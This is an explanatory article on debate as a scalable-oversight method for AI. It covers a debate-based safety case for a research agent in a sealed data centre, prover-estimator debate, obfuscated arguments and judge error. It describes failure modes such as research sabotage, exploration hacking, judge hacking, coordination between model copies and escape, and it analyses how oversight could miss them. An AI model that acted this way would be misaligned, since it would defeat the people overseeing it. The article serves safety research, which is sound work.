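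The gap between training and test accuracy was up to 14 points smaller with selection for winning debates than with selection for helping the judge find the correct answer. Test accuracy was often as good or better. Reedi and colleagues infer that competition encourages reasoning that transfers to new questions.

Results from Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their model's reward also held up better on new problems when it came from a judge rather than an answer key, and the difference was even larger with a fifth of the training data. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Tricks that fool a judge may therefore transfer more easily than good reasoning, so a small gap between training and test results doesn't show which of the two a debater has learned.

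In the run that Reedi and colleagues chart, rational prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. For this reason, they warn against optimising for persuasion alone. They also report a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. But that figure comes from ten questions and includes a category of deliberately inept prompts, for which the experimenters kept the worst performers. Much of the correlation may reflect the difference between competent and incompetent debaters, so it is weak evidence that the most persuasive competent debaters lead the judge to the truth.

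## A safety case that rests on debate

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system will be safe in the setting where people will use it, and gives evidence for each step. Before relying on debate training to make a powerful system safe, a developer would need a safety case that connects the training game to the system's behaviour in use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They intended it as a guide to research and say that nobody could make a strong case with current techniques.

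### A researcher in a sealed data centre

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that an AI company uses for its own AI research. The main danger is that the agent might sabotage this research, for example by faking experimental data or putting a bug in the code for a safety method.

The company keeps the agent in an offline data centre and sends it research questions. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and returns a document like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Another copy of the model, which can't run code, discusses ideas with the staff and needs a similar safety case.

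Debate continues while the agent is in use. The models debate each of its actions, for example, whether it is the right next step, and the company regularly retrains them on the results. A "checker" version of the model also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

The argument depends on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Main gap |
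|---|---|---|
| The debate game rewards honesty, which here means giving correct answers | A proof about the game, and tests of how well people judge the small questions that debates end in | Judges may make systematic errors that nobody knows about |
| Training reaches good play | A proof that good debaters with realistic computing power exist, rewards that have stopped rising, and evidence that the models aren't avoiding winning strategies | Nobody knows how to get the last kind of evidence |
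| Errors stay rare in use | Evidence that debate training continues during use and updates the models often enough | Retraining comes too late if one error is disastrous |
| The setting tolerates some errors | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, compared with how many the agent could get away with | An agent might do harm slowly, through statements that are true but misleading |

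The gap in the second row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Rewards would then level off, just as they would if the debaters had learned to play well. Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks. One is to freeze the first debater and train its opponent further, to see whether the first debater's reward falls. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and estimate how much reward more exploration would bring. They expect developers will also need new methods for looking inside the model.

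The fourth claim rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, each action has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. If each action has a 2 per cent chance of being bad, the chance of 30 or more rises to about one in fifty.

But a scheming agent's errors needn't be independent. It could make 30 errors in one run and none in the next two, and its average would still be 1 per cent. The case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as on the average. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors do as much damage as possible, and they rely on resets to stop the agent from coordinating across runs. They acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

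*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life, while AI safety cases tend to justify a system that already exists. The objection only partly applies to the debate sketch, because its sealed data centre and continued training are design decisions made for safety. But the sketch does start from a training method and work towards the hazards. It names three threats (sabotaged research, malicious code and the agent's escape) and analyses only the first.

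### Why a weak judge might be enough

The first claim has the most theory behind it. Irving and colleagues based it on complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They treated the judge as a computer limited to polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

- A judge who answers alone can solve the problems in the class P.
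- A judge who checks a single model's answer can solve those in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check.
- A judge who hears a debate with perfect play can solve those in PSPACE, which includes every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

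One of their examples is counting primes. There are 82,025 primes among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. Suppose a debater called Alice claims there are 82,026, and her opponent Bob objects.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The judge checks that her two figures add up to 82,026.
2. At least one figure must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice splits it again.
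3. After 20 rounds, one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime and finds that Alice was wrong about it.

The judge has only done 20 additions and tested one number, but Bob had to know which half was wrong every time. A computer can count the primes in this range, but no computer could if the range ran up to a number with hundreds of digits. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

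### One false step that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how debate can fail when debaters have limited abilities. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters can know that some step is false, but neither can work out which one.

Testing for primes gives a clean example. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. If it were, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. In fact it leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, though the test doesn't say what its factors are. Alice argues that 91 has no factor in any of these ranges:

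2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9

A number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root, which for 91 is about 9.5. If all four claims were true, 91 would therefore be prime. Only the claim about 6–7 is false.

Bob can easily find the 7. But suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two random 300-digit primes. A refined version of the remainder test still shows very quickly that it isn't prime, while no publicly known method could find the factors in a practical amount of time. Alice can divide the possible factors into ten ranges, then divide whichever range Bob picks into ten more, and so on. If Bob has to guess, his chance of still being on the right path after d rounds with q ranges each is

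1 / q^d

With ten ranges and three rounds, that is one in 1,000, so Alice's false argument nearly always survives and training gets almost no signal that it was wrong.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

Obfuscated arguments came up in the early experiments with human debaters, but later work has hardly tested for them. In online comments, Irving says that the later experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he hopes for datasets designed to probe it. In most of the tasks these experiments used, such as finding a quotation in a story or an input that breaks a program, a capable opponent can point to the error, so success on them is little evidence that debate can handle errors nobody can locate.

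### Writing out every step

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed this in 2023 and called it doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. Alice couldn't use her trick with the ranges, because she would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform.

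*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the extra work with the example of a large change to a company's software. In a recursive debate, the reviewer might challenge one function, then one step in it, then the behaviour of one library, until the judge only has to check which version of that library is in use. In a doubly-efficient debate, the programmer would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

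The judge needn't read all of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how few bits of a debate a judge has to read to decide it correctly. Suppose that a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer to a question. Then

bits the judge must read ≤ log₂ s + 3

The method is a form of cross-examination. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, it works as follows:

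1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate that she got wrong. Naming a gate takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.
3. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's two inputs and the output that Alice claimed. If she wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, the judge sees that she is wrong.

The judge has read 23 bits of a record more than a million bits long. The 2026 paper proves that a judge can decide any question that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. It also proves that judges can't do much better, since any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires reading at least about log₂ n bits.

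This is encouraging because debate might take little of people's time, but the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters. It also counts the bits the judge reads, not the effort of understanding them. If a person has to judge a difficult claim instead of one logic gate, the whole debate may depend on that single judgement, and nothing else the judge has read can make up for a mistake there.

### An opponent who only gives probabilities

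Prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind for their safety case, is meant to keep the speed of recursive debate without rewarding obfuscation. Bob only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false step.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
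3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The system draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the main claim would then be true. Alice gains or loses according to the formula below, and Bob gets the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round, the judge settles the remaining claim directly, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

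Alice's reward for a round = weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight grows each round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

Suppose Alice again claims that the 600-digit number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows from the remainder test that the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He also says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives every range a 90 per cent chance of containing none. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in this round. She then picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low. To keep the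 example short, suppose that the judge can check this range directly:

- Nine times in ten it contains no factor, and Alice gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.
- One time in ten it contains the factor, and she loses 0.9.

On average Alice gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and she would do no better by saying "too high". She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is, and by definition she doesn't when the argument is obfuscated.

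Bob can't win by doubting everything, either. Suppose Alice makes a true claim, Bob gives it a probability of 20 per cent, and she says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims then imply that the main claim is 95 per cent likely, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains an average of 0.75 times the weight. If he keeps lying, she follows the subclaim he is most wrong about until the judge settles it. Because the weights grow, her final gain is larger than her earlier losses.

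### Arguments that depend on every step

The protocol has trouble with a true claim that needs ten subclaims to be true at once. Bob can treat this claim as he treated the false one, by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. His estimate for each subclaim is only ten points too low, but if exactly one is false, the main claim is certainly false.

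Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, which they measure with a number ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

This must hold however the errors are distributed among the subclaims. In the example with ten necessary steps, the conclusion is certain to change when each step has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is at least 10. For a chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is at least 100.

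An argument from many independent pieces of evidence is more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Someone who wants to remove the majority has to overturn two of the eight. If they choose the two at random, each of the eight has a 25 per cent chance of being overturned. The probability that the conclusion changes is then 1, which is 4 × 0.25, so ρ is 4.

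The theorem also requires an Alice who can answer every subclaim that comes up. It then promises two things:

- **Completeness**: an honest Alice with a stable argument earns a positive reward on average, whatever Bob does. With d rounds after the start, this is at least 1/ρ^(d+1).
- **Soundness**: for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. He needs more computing power than she does, but only by a limited factor.

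If Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds his best response, her best strategy is to answer correctly in almost all cases. This guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the verdict in any one debate may still be wrong.

The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If the only available argument for a true conclusion is unstable, the protocol rejects it. This rules out most mathematical proofs, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. No one knows whether most questions in AI research have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence on this point blank.

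### What the proof leaves to training

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody has those answers in practice, so training would have to find a similar Bob from the rewards alone.

The limit on Bob's computing power also offers limited reassurance, because it can be very high. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false. With 12 subclaims, like the 12 studies, that factor is about 69 billion. With fewer subclaims, Bob needs much less computing power, but the protocol improves on older ones only if ρ is well below q, so designers can't make q very small. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might need far less.

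The theory is still changing. The original 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability didn't support the proof. Three researchers who found and fixed the error became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since proposed another protocol, which it calls instance-optimal. In complexity theory, this usually means close to the best possible on each problem, not only on the hardest ones.

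Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used the QuALITY stories and small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the judge. The estimator learned from the Brier score, which is the average of

(truth − probability)²

where truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, and lower is better.

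The models learned very little. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. In a printed debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, although it could read the story.

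Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives don't automatically produce a game that models can learn, and they call the failure structural. Their summary says that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The results don't support either statement well. The models may have failed because they were too small to break a claim into sensible parts, and the prover barely changed, so it hadn't learned to exploit anything. The estimator also learned from the judge's verdicts on the subclaims, whereas in the real protocol the judge decides only the last claim. The experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments, and Guan and Hou themselves say that it doesn't refute the protocol.

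The safety case's second claim needs its own evidence. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence for it, namely that computers can efficiently find the equilibrium in games small enough to write out as a table. Larger Gemini models learned a simpler debate game in 2026, but only after the experimenters limited how much the critic could write, to stop it from exploiting the judge.

### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

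All of these theorems treat human judgement as an oracle, a device that answers small questions, and define the correct answer by the oracle's answers. Even a perfect proof would therefore guarantee only that debate reaches the conclusion a person would reach after examining every branch of the argument. If people are wrong about the small questions, debate can work as designed and still reward a false answer.

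Buhl and colleagues deal with this by splitting the first claim in two. They imagine an enormous computation that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and records a judge's verdict on each ending. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, and that the computation's answers are mostly true. Proofs about debate help only in showing that the answers match.

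Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a similar division. It treats the judge's answers as partly random and requires the whole procedure to be safe despite both noise and systematic errors. Noise is easier to handle, because a majority vote over many independent answers removes most of it. But as with juries, voting makes the result less accurate when a bias leads most judges to the same wrong answer.

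Systematic errors can also matter more than their frequency suggests, because the debaters influence which question the judge finally sees. Suppose a judge is reliably wrong about one small question in 100. A debate with ten subclaims in each of three rounds has 1,000 possible endings, so about ten of them would lead to a wrong verdict. Choosing an ending at random would produce a wrong verdict 1 per cent of the time, but a debater who has learned to recognise such questions can steer towards them, or write subclaims that lead to more of them, which is the simplest theoretical form of judge hacking.

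Splitting an argument into subclaims creates another weakness. A debater can use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks true but the argument as a whole is invalid. A judge who sees only the last subclaim won't notice. Cross-examination can catch the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges carefully, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. But a dishonest debater might block a question that would expose its dishonesty. To test judges, developers could run trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known, though good judgement there may not carry over to questions nobody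 can check. A model would stand in for the human judge most of the time, so the developer would also have to show that this model doesn't deliberately misrepresent people's judgement.

### A growing gap between judge and debaters

The theory doesn't predict how quickly oversight gets worse as the supervised system gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this by treating oversight as a contest between players of unequal ability, with debate as one of four games. A player's Elo rating in each game depends on its general ability. The rating is flat while the player is below the level needed to play competently, then rises linearly with general ability until the player has mastered the game, and is flat after that.

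Because of this shape, the same gap in general ability can have very different effects. If both players are on the rising part, the stronger one gains an advantage in proportion to the gap, but once both have mastered the game, making one of them more capable changes nothing. The critic–judge gap also affected whether debate helped with code, so a result from one pair of models may be weak evidence about another pair.

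Engels and colleagues also study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. Whether several small steps are better than one large step depends on the game. In an invented example, suppose that the final system is 400 points stronger than the first supervisor, and that the rules give the supervisor a 400-point advantage at each step:

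| Steps | Supervisor's net lead at each step | Chance that one step works | Chance that all steps work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Each smaller step is safer, but more steps are needed, and one failure is enough to put an untrustworthy system in charge of the next step. With these numbers, two steps give the best chance of success, but that chance is still far below what a safety case would need.

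### Whether it could work in time

Buhl and colleagues accept that their fourth claim will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a few errors could cause a catastrophe. They mainly hope that earlier systems, used under careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe. They also suggest using debate to check an agent's proposed actions before it carries any out.

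At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people. Irving, now chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

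The safety case that Irving co-wrote contains support for both positions. On the optimistic side, it replaces the vague question of whether a model is scheming with the narrower question of whether the model is passing up reward in a clearly defined game. Researchers can work on that question step by step, and the correction of the stability theorem shows that they can find and fix errors in the theory.

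A pessimist can answer that all four claims have to hold at once, that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, and that the case is weakest for the systems that matter most. The institutions involved would also have to reset the data centre every time, continue the retraining and throw away papers that failed a check, even when competitors were moving faster. Buhl and colleagues recommend regular outside verification that a company is following its own procedure, which no improvement to the debate game could replace.
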